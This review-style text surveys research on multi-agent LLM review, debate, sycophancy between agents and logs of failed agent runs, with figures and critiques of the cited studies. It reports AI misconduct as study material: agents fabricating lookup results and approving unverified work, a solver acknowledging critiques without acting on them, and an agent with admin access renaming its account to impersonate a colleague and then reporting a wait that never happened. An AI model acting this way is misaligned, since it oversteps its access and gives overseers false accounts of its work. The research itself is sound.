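The 64.5% figure comes from planted errors and does not apply to errors that models make on their own. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected mistakes as if a user had written them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Presenting a draft as someone else's work may therefore remove one obstacle to correction but still leave most natural errors in place, because the model that made a mistake often lacks the knowledge to recognize it.

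### From a correct critique to a changed answer

Even an accurate critique may have no effect on the next draft. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organising review on 4,181 olympiad problems, with gpt-oss-120b in every role. In the pipeline version, a planner broke the problem down, a solver wrote the answer, and a reviewer decided whether to submit it or send it back. In the shared version, three equal agents discussed one current answer and submitted it only once all three approved.

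| | Pipeline | Shared answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful critiques that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Repairs guided by the reviewer | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Right answers kept despite a false warning | 92% | 71% |
| Right on first submission | 72.8% | 78.6% |

The pipeline's reviewer was more often right, but the solver acted on only a third of its useful critiques. In one run, the reviewer supplied a corrected final answer and the pipeline still submitted the old one. As in Tanveer's experiment, this resistance also made the pipeline better at keeping right answers when the reviewer was mistaken.

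Part of the difference in uptake comes from the rules of the two systems. Agents that must all approve one shared answer will change it more readily than a solver that receives advice in a separate field and can ignore it. Tanveer's pipeline sent the drafter its solution and the critique together and asked for a revision. Justified rejections changed the answer in 78% of cases with self-review and 89% with review by gpt-oss-20b. The models and problems differ, but having a separate reviewer clearly does not always lead to low uptake.

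Yang and colleagues also tried to increase uptake by requiring the solver to acknowledge each critique. Uptake instead fell from 33.6% to 17.5%, and final accuracy, which includes retries after a failed submission, fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. The solver could satisfy the requirement by acknowledging a critique without changing its answer. A developer who reads only the messages between agents could then think the review was working.

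Putting the critique directly into the solver's working context raised final accuracy to 86.3%, slightly above the original pipeline's, but uptake fell from 33.6% to 22.7%. Higher uptake therefore cannot explain the improvement, and the evidence that uptake is the main cause of the gap between the two systems is weaker than the large differences in the table suggest. In a smaller test with Gemma 3 27B, the pipeline's reviewer was again more precise and its critiques again had lower uptake (9.2%, compared with 74.2%), but the ranking of the systems by accuracy changed.

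### Revisions that replace one error with another

A refiner that accepts a critique still has to find the right answer. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) examined 14 combinations of model, test and method on maths and science questions. Some models reviewed their own answers, while others took part in a debate. When a model changed an answer, the new answer was wrong 53% to 94% of the time, depending on the combination.

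"Detection" in this paper means only that the answer changed, so a model that recalculates carelessly counts the same as one that spots a mistake. By this measure, models differ greatly in how often they change their answers when reviewing their own work. GPT-4.1 changed 10% of its answers to hard maths problems and 22% of its answers to graduate-level science questions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash changed 1% and 5%, respectively.

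Nilayam and colleagues infer that more agents or more rounds cannot raise accuracy as long as most changed answers end up wrong. This does not follow, because replacing one wrong answer with another does not lower accuracy. In Tanveer's self-review condition, 26 of the 35 changed answers (74%) ended up wrong, but 23 of those 26 had already been wrong, and overall accuracy did not fall.

The paper also states that less than 2% of all changes were to right answers, but its results for GPT-4.1 on the science questions are hard to reconcile with that. About a third of the changed answers ended up right, so revision corrected roughly 7% of all answers. Accuracy still fell by two points, so about 9% of all answers must have gone from right to wrong, which would be over 40% of the changes. Answers that the grading program could not read might explain some of the discrepancy, but they made up less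 than 6% of the total. Changes from right to wrong were probably a much larger part of the problem than the paper suggests.

Replacing one wrong answer with another still matters to someone reading a report, even though it doesn't change the accuracy score. If the clinic's 41% becomes 24%, the figure is still wrong, but it now appears to have been reviewed and corrected.

### Agents that test their own work

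Running programs gives a model better evidence about its work than rereading does. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models that solve tasks by typing commands into a computer. For each run, AI judges identified when the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the commands up to that point on a fresh machine and graded the solution, so that they could compare the grade with the agent's own check.

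The agents checked their work in 99.5% of runs, although their basic prompt did not tell them to. On average, the first round of checks caught 61% of the wrong solutions, and the agents then repaired 49% of the errors they found. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time, but only 52% of the solutions that passed were correct.

| Model | First solution right | Wrong solutions detected | Detected errors repaired | Final accuracy |
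|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 75% | 79% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 54% | 76% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 71% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21% | 66% | 33% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 24% | 27% |
| Average of all ten | 32% | 61% | 49% | 57% |

The stronger models detected a smaller share of their errors but repaired far more of those they detected. Their detection rate is probably low because their errors are harder to spot, rather than because they are careless. Weak models write many programs that crash at once, while the mistakes that remain in a strong model's work are more likely to pass a simple test.

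One run by GLM-5.2 shows how much a good error message can help. The agent had to complete a proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n* in Coq, a program that checks proofs. Its first complete version failed, and Coq reported the line and the two expressions that did not match. The agent worked out that it had applied an assumption in the wrong direction and replaced that step, and the proof compiled.

The 61% figure also understates what the agents eventually caught, because it covers only the first round of checks. Putting GPT-5.5's rates into the accuracy formula, and ignoring damage, gives 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.50 × 0.75, or about 68%. Its final accuracy was 79%. Most of the 11-point difference must come from errors that the first checks missed and the agent fixed later. Repeated checking can therefore improve accuracy when each round can produce new evidence, unlike rereading the same text.

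Luo and colleagues then used these results to train smaller models. A small model wrote a first solution, a stronger one took over to check and repair it, and the small model learned from the stronger one's part. Qwen3.5-27B improved from 46% to 63%, compared with 55% when it learned from complete solutions by the stronger model. Fewer than 2% of its runs went from a right solution to a wrong one. The model seems to have improved because it practiced on the kind of draft it would have to repair.

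### Supplying the correct fact

In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) tested critiques that provide the right value as well as reporting an error. They used 528 prompts and four models. A program extracted claims, such as molecular formulas, from a model's answer and looked them up in scientific databases. If a claim failed the check, the program sent the model the reference value and asked it to answer again.

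The models repaired 80% to 97% of the errors that the program caught. The share of errors it caught varied much more, from 19% to 94% depending on the type of claim. For molecular formulas, the program caught 82% of errors and the models repaired 97% of those, which cut the error rate from 22% to 4%. For formation energies, a measure of a compound's stability, the program caught only 19% of errors, and the error rate fell from 31% to 24%.

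Without outside facts, review made the same models worse. When they critiqued their own formation energies, they corrected 35 wrong answers but made 55 right answers wrong. The researchers also tried a warning signal that needed no database and flagged a value if the model gave different values when asked repeatedly. The share of errors detected rose to about 95%, but the error rate did not fall. The signal also flagged nearly all of one model's correct answers, and it did not supply correct values to replace wrong ones. Only 46% of the regenerated answers were right. That figure is not directly comparable with the 80% to 97%, because many of the flagged answers were already right, but the lack of overall improvement supports the same conclusion.

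Readily accepting a supplied fact is dangerous when the fact is wrong. The program initially flagged 116 values for the band gap, a property of semiconductors. Of these, 107 were correct experimental measurements that differed from the database because it held calculated values. In a test on physical constants, an outdated reference value led the program to reject right answers, and leading models then changed some of them to wrong ones. Correcting the reference value eliminated those harmful changes. A reviewer with an authoritative source therefore needs to reject correct answers even less often than a reviewer whose objections the refiner can easily dismiss.

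Correcting a fact also did not guarantee a correct conclusion. In 52 further tasks, the final answer depended on a fact that the program could check, such as a molar mass calculated from a formula. Checking only that fact left accuracy about the same (83% before, 80% after). The models often failed to carry the correction through the calculation, and needless revisions made 8% of the correct answers wrong. When the program also calculated the final quantity and sent it to the model, accuracy rose to 90%. The clinic report's recommendation depends on its waiting-time figure in the same way.

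### Single answers and unrestricted refiners

Most of these experiments use problems with one checkable answer, so it is easy to count how often revision repairs or damages an answer. A revised report can improve in one place and get worse in another. It can also change in ways that don't arise in an olympiad problem, such as making a firm recommendation tentative. Whether that change is a repair depends on the evidence, which a grading program that compares two numbers cannot assess.

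The problems are also harder than much routine work. Tanveer's drafter was wrong almost half the time, so there were far more errors to fix in review than in a pipeline where the drafts are mostly sound.

None of these experiments included an instruction for the refiner to preserve earlier conclusions, so the inertia they measured occurred in models that were free to change everything. If Tanveer's drafter had received such an instruction and obeyed it fully, accuracy would have stayed at 52% with every reviewer. The instruction would have lowered accuracy by 12 points with gpt-oss-20b as reviewer and by 6 points with self-review, and would have made no difference with Llama. It therefore does the most harm when the reviewer is good.

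A model is unlikely to fully obey an instruction to keep a conclusion unchanged, since Claude Sonnet corrected flattering numbers against the lead author's wishes. But Sonnet had received recalculated values, while the refiner in Tanveer's experiment had only another model's opinion and kept nine wrong answers without being told to. Adding "Keep the conclusion unchanged" to Tanveer's revision prompt and counting how many of the 12 repairs the model still makes would measure the instruction's effect directly.

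## Experiments on discussion among several models

In most of the revision experiments, one model objected to an answer and another decided how to respond. In multi-agent debate, every model drafts an answer, reads the others' answers and can revise its own. Debate is meant to lead the group to the right answer because that answer has better arguments behind it. The experiments test whether this happens or whether agents just move towards the majority's answer.

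### How a debate works

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, used a common form of debate:

1. Each agent answers the question alone and explains its reasoning.
2. Each agent receives the question again, together with its own previous answer and the other agents' answers, and writes an updated answer.
3. The agents repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The most common final answer becomes the group's answer.

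Suppose three agents read the clinic's table, where the correct figure is 14%. If one answers 14% and two answer 41%, a vote gives the wrong figure, and discussion helps if the first agent persuades one of the others. If two start with 14%, the vote is right, and discussion can only leave it unchanged or make it wrong. As with review, the value of debate depends on how often each case occurs.

Some debates end with a judge's decision instead of a vote. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao and colleagues gave a judge the debate so far and told it to select one debater's answer, so it could not give a correct answer if every debater's answer was wrong.

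### Measuring sycophancy between agents

Yao and colleagues define a sycophantic agent as one that agrees excessively with another, "prioritizing harmony over fulfilling its designed communication objectives". A sycophantic debater gives up a correct answer to agree with a wrong one, while a sycophantic judge repeats a confident or polished answer without checking it.

Nobody can observe an agent's priorities directly, so the researchers used three measures of behaviour. The disagreement collapse rate covers debates in which the agents start out disagreeing and at least one of them is right:

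collapse rate = (such debates that do not end with every agent right) / (all such debates)

When there is a judge, the rate is the share of these debates in which the judge picks a wrong answer. The negative agreement rate measures how often an agent abandons a correct answer during a disagreement. GPT-5-mini assigns the sycophancy score by reading the transcript and rating each agent from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (pure echo).

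On questions about everyday knowledge, debaters with higher sycophancy scores abandoned correct answers more often (a correlation of 0.90). Yao and colleagues conclude that agents usually do this through superficial agreement. However, part of the correlation comes from the scoring method, because GPT-5-mini was instructed to look for agents that changed their responses to match others. An agent that gives up a correct answer in a two-way debate often adopts the other agent's answer, so it can count as sycophantic even if a bad argument persuaded it.

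The table shows the results for debates between copies of Qwen3-32B, with the collapse rate in brackets. MMLU Pro covers academic subjects and CommonsenseQA covers everyday knowledge.

| Debate | One agent alone | Without a judge | With a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, MMLU Pro | 66.5% | 66.6% (63%) | 71.1% (46%) |
| Three agents, MMLU Pro | 66.5% | 72.1% (32%) | 72.8% (36%) |
| Two agents, CommonsenseQA | 85.5% | 83.6% (82%) | 86.7% (41%) |
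| Three agents, CommonsenseQA | 85.5% | 85.6% (43%) | 86.1% (50%) |

The 82% is less alarming than it looks because it includes debates in which the two agents still disagreed at the end. The judge's rate includes no such cases, since a judge has to choose. A better comparison for the judge is a coin toss between the two original answers, which would be wrong 50% of the time. Across all the two-agent debates, including those with Llama 3.3 70B, the judge was wrong 36% to 46% of the time, so it was only slightly better than chance at telling a right answer from a wrong one.

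Three agents did clearly better than one on MMLU Pro. The study doesn't compare them with a simple vote among three independent answers, so voting alone may account for much of the gain.

### Mixing agreeable and contrary agents

Yao and colleagues then used prompts to set each debater's agreeableness on a scale from 1, a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees, to 8, a "peacemaker" that seeks harmony even when that makes it less accurate. They tested every combination of two settings in two-agent debates.

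Two copies of Qwen scored between 82.0% and 83.9% on CommonsenseQA across 45 combinations of prompts, compared with 83.6% without the prompts. The pair scored lowest when both were peacemakers. In debates between Qwen and Llama, accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 82.1% across 81 combinations, compared with 81.0% without the prompts. The largest difference between the best and worst combinations in any setting was 5.9 percentage points, on MMLU Pro.

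The researchers recommend mixing peacemakers and troublemakers, since a group where nobody yields cannot settle on the right answer either. The evidence for mixing them is weak. The best Qwen–Llama pair on CommonsenseQA was two troublemakers, and the best of 81 combinations will usually beat the baseline slightly by luck. The evidence against pairing two very agreeable agents is more consistent.

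Changing the judge's agreeableness made almost no difference, which suggests that telling a weak reviewer to be more independent may not fix it.

### From right answers to wrong ones

To see what discussion adds, Wynn and colleagues compared a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. They formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which are all more than two years old. Each group answered 100 questions from each of three tests, and the researchers repeated this with five random samples. Four of the groups show the range of results:

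| Group | Everyday knowledge | Academic subjects | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| One of each model | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |

Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on everyday knowledge. Many of the changes are small enough to be due to chance, but the losses of 7 to 12 points are too large for that. Adding a weaker model to two stronger models often lowered accuracy, even though the stronger models were in the majority.

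When agents changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent gave it. Conformity would produce this pattern, but so would sensible caution, because disagreement from all the other agents is some evidence that an answer is wrong.

People give less partisan answers to factual questions when they are paid for being right. To test for sycophancy, the researchers promised each agent a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and told it to maximise its total. The agents abandoned correct answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often.

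This shows that the prompt is a poor remedy, but not whether the agents are sycophantic. The payoff was only described in the prompt, so it could not change the model as training would. And an agent that treats its peers' agreement as evidence has no reason to stop following them when it is told to be correct.

### Conformity, distraction and the vote

Debate changes several things at once. Agents see other views, but they also get a longer prompt and another attempt at the question. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, added controls to separate these effects. They built teams of ten copies of one model, using Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B. Each agent answered once and then revised its answer twice under one of three conditions:

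- In debate, it saw its nine teammates' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning.
- In self-correction, it got the same kind of revision prompt with only its own previous answer.
- In the noise condition, it saw reasoning about unrelated problems.

The team then voted. The maths problems contained unusually large numbers, and the multiple-choice questions came from subjects such as college physics and accounting. Qwen attempted 1,017 of the maths problems, and every other result in the table comes from 100 questions. The researchers ran each test three times.

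| Model and test | One agent, one attempt | Debate | Unrelated text | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, maths | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral, maths | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama, maths | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral, multiple choice | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama, multiple choice | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

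Self-correction beat debate in every row, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Some of the gain from revision probably came from having more space, because the first prompt limited each solution to four lines. A single Qwen agent with more space scored 43.5% on the maths problems.

Bertalanič and Fortuna name conformity as one of three causes of the failures of debate. They measure it as the share of agents whose new answer matches the most common peer answer from the previous round. It reached 85.5% for Qwen on the multiple-choice questions. The measure probably overstates conformity, because it seems to count agents that already held the majority answer and kept it. About 87% of the agents on a Qwen team agreed before any discussion. In a further test with the larger Qwen2.5 32B, the rate was 95.4% even though the agents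 abandoned none of their correct answers.

The share of correct answers that agents abandon is more informative. On the maths problems, Qwen agents abandoned 6.9% of their correct answers after debate, 6.2% after self-correction and 7.1% after reading unrelated text. Apparently, agents rarely abandoned correct answers because of their teammates' views.

Another cause is disruption from extra context, seen most clearly in Ministral's maths results. Its agents abandoned 70% of their correct answers in debate, yet they agreed with one another less than self-correcting agents did, the opposite of what conformity would produce. Adding teammates' reasoning cut accuracy from 48.3% to 20.7%, a loss of about 28 points, while adding unrelated text instead cut it by 17 points, to 31.3%. In 56 of the 100 attempts where self-correction succeeded and debate failed, most of the team had been right before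 the discussion, so the failures often did not come from missing knowledge.

A short output limit can make debate look less effective than it is. When Ministral could write only 350 tokens per answer on the multiple-choice questions, 82% of its final debate outputs broke off before giving an answer, and debate scored 26.3 points below self-correction. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the gap shrank to 3.3 points.

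The remaining cause is the vote. The oracle gap is the share of questions that at least one agent answers correctly, minus the share that the team answers correctly. For Llama on the multiple-choice questions, the gap was 24.3 points (69.3% − 45.0%). But self-correcting Llama teams had a gap of 41.7 points, so discussion did not create the problem. The gap also overstates the team's ability, because an agent can be right by chance. If ten agents guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time.

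### What happens when every peer is wrong

When an agent abandons a correct answer in a debate, it is often unclear whether it knew the answer or had guessed it. Kumarappan and Mujoo reduced this uncertainty by using 400 humanities questions to which Llama 3.1 8B gave the right answer with a probability above 80%. They then added arguments that three other models had written in advance for one wrong answer, and a sentence claiming that all three agreed.

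| Source of the wrong answer | Flip rate, persuasive arguments | Flip rate, weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| A user's blunt assertion, with no other models | 44.0% | – |
| Three models quoted in the user's message | 75.8% | 30.3% |
| The same text as Llama's own earlier messages | 97.8% | 93.0% |
| The same text as the output of a tool | 98.0% | 99.8% |

The range of 44% to 98% that Kumarappan and Mujoo report comes from the column for persuasive arguments. They measured these rates from the model's activations (the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next), not from its written answers. They counted a flip when the activations at layer 25 were closer to the typical pattern for the wrong option than to the pattern for the right one. The prompt also ended with "The correct answer is (", so the model could not write out any reasoning before answering. A reviewer that can work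 through a problem first may resist persuasion better.

With the arguments unnamed and the closing sentence removed, the flip rate was 35.8%. Restoring only a sentence saying that all three perspectives agreed raised it to 81.0%.

Disagreement had a similarly strong effect. When one of the three models argued for the right answer, the flip rate fell to 5.3% when the discussion appeared in the user's message, 24.5% in Llama's own earlier messages and 44.3% in the tool output. Stating the right answer without an argument produced 80% to 90% of this reduction, so Llama seems to have responded mainly to which answers had support and much less to the reasons. Kumarappan and Mujoo recommend building dissent into pipelines, but their dissenter was always right, which a real pipeline cannot guarantee, and Llama already knew the answer.

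### Finding the change inside the model

Kumarappan and Mujoo used activation patching to find where in the network the wrong claims take effect. In one question, Llama correctly says that Kant considered only a good will to be good without qualification, but switches to "right action" after reading the other models' claims. The method works like this:

1. Run the model on the question alone and save its activations at every layer.
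2. Run it again with the wrong claims in the prompt.
3. During the second run, replace the activations at one layer with the saved ones and let the remaining layers finish.
4. Check how much of the right answer's lost probability comes back, then repeat with a different layer.

If replacing the activations at a layer restores the right answer, the claims had already led the model away from that answer by that layer. In Llama, which has 32 layers, replacing activations at layers 10 to 12 had no effect. Recovery began at layer 14, and from layer 18 onwards the replacement restored 96.8% of the lost probability. Further tests traced the change to attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from other parts of the text.

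The useful finding is that recovery starts abruptly at layer 14. The replacement activations come from a run that already gave the right answer, so copying them in late enough is bound to restore it. The 96.8% therefore doesn't mean the researchers found a way to repair answers.

Subtracting a multiple of the average difference between activations with and without pressure worked less well than copying activations from a clean run on the same question. The subtraction lowered the probability of the planted wrong answer by 32.5 percentage points but raised that of the right answer by only 10.5. Much of the difference went to other wrong options.

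### Is training on human approval to blame?

Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute sycophancy largely to RLHF, because human raters tend to prefer agreeable responses. Wynn and colleagues also suggest RLHF as a possible cause. Neither team tested models trained without it.

Kumarappan and Mujoo compared base and post-trained versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen under three kinds of pressure. The base version flipped at least as often as the post-trained version in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and both exceptions were Mistral. When the claims appeared as the model's own earlier messages, Qwen's flip rate was 92.0% before post-training and 37.9% after it.

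This is strong evidence that models can defer to a claimed consensus without training on human approval. It is weaker evidence about what RLHF does, because the post-trained models had also learned from example answers. Comparing one model immediately before and after its RLHF stage would isolate its effect.

Base and post-trained models may also produce the same output for different reasons. A base model continues text, and a document in which three sources name option A will probably name A again. A post-trained model might choose A because raters rewarded agreement. In the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, the wrong answer overtook the right one at nearly the same layer in the base and post-trained versions, which makes a shared mechanism more likely but does not prove it.

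Kumarappan and Mujoo cite a formal proof by Shapira, Benade and Procaccia that RLHF amplifies a tendency the base model already has. Both results can be true if other parts of post-training weaken that tendency. Changing RLHF alone is therefore unlikely to stop reviewers from deferring to drafts.

### When one agent knows something the others don't

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two experiments that show why trying to reduce conformity by teaching agents to be more sceptical can backfire.

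In one experiment, a Claude model made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The model was not warned about this, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so it could find the liar by spotting contradictions. As the lying rate increased, Mythos 5 kept its accuracy near 85%, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

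The other experiment used a "hidden profile", a design from research on human groups. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, while facts known only to individual agents decisively favoured the better one. After a discussion, the agents voted. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. Guessing would have been right half the time, and a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

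A hypothetical example shows how greater scepticism can help in the first experiment and hurt in the second. Suppose an agent's evidence favours one option by 4 to 1, and a teammate then reports a fact that supports the other. If the agent assumes teammates are right 90% of the time, the report multiplies the odds for the other option by nine. If the agent assumes 60%, the report multiplies them by only 1.5.

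| | Teammate trusted at 90% | Teammate trusted at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| The teammate is lying | 69% for the lie: wrong choice | 27% for the lie: right choice |
| The teammate has the decisive fact | 69% for the truth: right choice | 27% for the truth: wrong choice |

Less trust protects the agent from the liar but also makes it overrule the correct dissenter. Anthropic concludes that trust has to depend on the source and the situation, just as a court discounts testimony from someone with an interest in the outcome but still protects a lone witness. However, Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, so a model that is better at telling good reports from bad ones can improve on both.

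When a discussion fails, the group results do not show whether an agent never mentioned its private fact or mentioned it and got no response. This matters if only the clinic's reviewer has the waiting-time table, because a reviewer that omits the 14% needs a prompt that asks for contrary evidence, while a refiner that ignores the figure needs a different fix.

### The order of the reviewers

In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025), placing the correct view last significantly improved accuracy on reasoning tasks. Developers cannot apply this rule directly without knowing which view is correct, so the study proposes using the agents' consistency to approximate this ordering.

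The newsletter alphasignalai reported in *How LLMs Compute the Right Answer, Then Match the Swarm's Wrong One* that reordering the reviewers changed accuracy by up to 0.24. The figure comes from *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026), in which models had to work out an identification code from three linked facts mixed in with irrelevant log entries. The prompt also contained a wrong code and the claim that named reviewers had already agreed on it.

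In a setting based on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, GPT-5.4 was right in 37% of two-reviewer trials when the prompt named Claude before GPT, and in 61% when it named GPT first. In a setting based on programming tasks, the figures were 21% and 31%.

In the experiment, GPT-5.4 only read a sentence about the reviewers and no reviewers took part, so the result concerns the order of names in a prompt. Shehata and Li attribute the effect to the reviewer named first, but swapping two names also changes which one comes last. The newsletter also found that the paper gives contradictory directions for one order effect for Gemini, and that the researchers released no code or prompts. The 0.24 is best read as the largest effect in one artificial test.

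Other results suggest that names and positions matter less than agreement. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's test, naming the three models did not increase the effect of claiming that they agreed. In the Qwen debates on multiple-choice questions, agents' answers matched the first listed peer's answer 79.1% of the time and the majority's 85.5%. Still, running a pipeline's tests with the reviewers in several orders takes little effort and shows whether the verdicts change.

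### From debate to a one-way pipeline

Debaters have an advantage over most reviewers because they answer the question before they see anyone else's answer, so a debate transcript can show that an agent changed its mind. A reviewer usually reads the draft first and may never form a separate view, and its approval doesn't show what it would have concluded alone. Asking the reviewer for its own answer before it sees the draft would provide a record of its independent conclusion.

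In a one-way pipeline, the drafter may never get to reply to the reviewer. If the reviewer wrongly objects to the 14% in a correct report, the drafter cannot point to the table. The reviewer also cannot repeat a correct objection to 41% if the refiner ignores it. However, a stage that runs only once cannot lose a correct answer over several rounds of discussion.

Debate results that depend on a majority apply poorly to a pipeline with one drafter and one reviewer. Llama resisted three wrong opinions in the user's message when a fourth was right, but a reviewer with one draft has no opposing opinion to consider. The closest result to this situation is the 44% flip rate after a single user's assertion, and a draft may be more persuasive than an assertion because it includes supporting reasons.

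The effect of message format probably carries over better to review pipelines. The same false claims influenced Llama far more when presented as its own earlier messages or as tool output than when quoted by the user. Pipeline software has to put the draft into one of these formats, and developers may choose one for convenience without testing the alternatives.

In either arrangement, copies of one model can make the same choice without discussion. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same programming project at once, 18 of them created a branch with the same name.

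Yang and colleagues compared a pipeline with a shared discussion and found that working together added little on the easiest problems and much more from the fourth difficulty level upwards. Their discussion required every agent to approve the answer, while the voting teams in *The Cost of Consensus* had no such rule. For the clinic report, letting the drafter reply may matter less than requiring someone to settle the reviewer's objection before the report goes out.

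## Records of failed agent runs and of AI peer review

In experiments, researchers usually plant an error or ask a question with a known answer. Logs of ordinary runs contain errors that nobody planted, so researchers have to work out afterwards where each run went wrong. They can also use the logs to check whether any agent resolved an objection before the result was released. For peer review, researchers can compare an AI panel's output with conference records of what human reviewers wrote.

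### Incorrect verification as a category

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the most widely used list of multi-agent failures, a taxonomy called MAST. It is based on a close study of 150 logs and has 14 types of failure in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification. The resulting dataset has labels for more than 1,600 runs from seven multi-agent frameworks.

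The verification group has three types of failure. In the clinic example, premature termination would mean that the pipeline publishes the report before the review finishes. Incomplete verification would mean that the reviewer comments on the style but never looks at the figures. Incorrect verification, which adding a review stage does not address, would mean that the reviewer compares the 41% with the table and approves it anyway.

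The MAST label "incorrect verification" can apply both to a reviewer that overlooks an error and to one that notices it but approves the work. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies the second failure separately as "detection without consequence", for which incorrect verification is the nearest MAST equivalent. In Nguyen and Bagci's experiment, the paper reviewers that quoted wrong numbers but barely lowered their scores may have been closer to this second kind.

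### Where errors entered in 95 failed runs

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces errors from their origin to the final failure in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Two systems account for 88 of the runs, all from Who&When, a public collection of failures on question-answering tasks. In Magentic-One (29 runs), an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. In CaptainAgent (59 runs), a manager assembles a team of agents with expert roles. The other seven come from the MAST data.

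One instance of Claude read each log from start to finish and filled in a form with 38 fields. The fields included the earliest fault that contributed to the failure, any evidence against it from before or after, who flagged a problem, and what happened next. Claude had to cite a step or line in the log for each event.

In the Who&When runs, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In a 50-step run, that would put the fault at step 9 and the visible failure more than 30 steps later. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the faults were wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as a result for a lookup that no agent had performed, and 11% were observations that an agent misread or dropped.

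People had marked the decisive mistake in each Who&When run. In 37 of the 88 runs, Claude placed the origin of the mistake earlier than they did, usually because a plan or fact sheet already contained the wrong assumption and the step they had marked only acted on it. The first draft in a review pipeline has a similar position to that plan or fact sheet.

### Evidence that nobody used

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 32 of those, the evidence was already there when the error occurred. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs. In 41 runs, it was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but continued without acting on it. These last two groups make up 88% of the 68 runs.

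A problem was flagged in 29 runs (31%). The flag came from the agent that had made the mistake or its orchestrator in 17 of these runs, from a tool or verifier in nine, and from another agent in three. In 14 further runs, an agent only expressed a doubt, such as "please verify", and the other agents ignored it.

Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan. Four responses partly corrected the error, and none fully corrected it. For example, Magentic-One's orchestrator can detect that the agents are going in circles, but its new plan only gave them a different next step. The plan still relied on the mistaken belief behind the repetition, so the agents got stuck again in a different way. A refiner would make the same mistake if it responded to an objection by softening the clinic report's recommendation but left the 41% figure unchanged.

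### A verifier that approved simulated distances

In one run, the verifier noted that the distances in a list of gyms were "simulated", but still reported the gyms as verified. That note alone was reason enough to reject the result. A later agent that received only the word "verified" would have had no sign of the problem.

Wang and colleagues found incorrect verification in 44 of the 95 runs. The original fault was a fabrication in 16 of these, a wrong decision in 16, a corrupted handoff in six, a misread observation in four and a defective brief in two. To catch a fabrication, the verifier needed to check the fact's source. To catch a corrupted handoff, it needed the user's original question, because the manager had given the team a garbled or different task, and even a flawless check of the answer would have missed that.

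The paper describes another run in more detail. It is not one of the 95 and has no reviewer, but it shows how a false belief can survive in plain sight:

1. An agent in a simulated software company has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository is, then copy the repository and start a server.
2. The agent is logged in to the company chat as an administrator. Instead of looking for Alex in the directory, it renames its own account "Alex Turner".
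3. It sends the question to a different colleague, addressed to Alex.
4. It now believes that it has asked Alex. Two observations in the log show otherwise.
5. For the remaining 81 turns it reports that it is waiting for a reply. The run ends with nothing copied and the account still renamed.

Every turn after step 4 is a sensible response to the belief formed in that step, so a check limited to whether each action followed from the previous one would pass them all.

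### What a sample of failures can show

The study's design almost guarantees the finding that no response fully removed the error, because the form records a fault whose consequences reached the failure, which excludes any fault the agents completely fixed. Such repairs did occur. In 11 runs, Claude placed the origin later than the human label, and in most of those the labelled step was a real error that the agents repaired before a different fault caused the run to fail.

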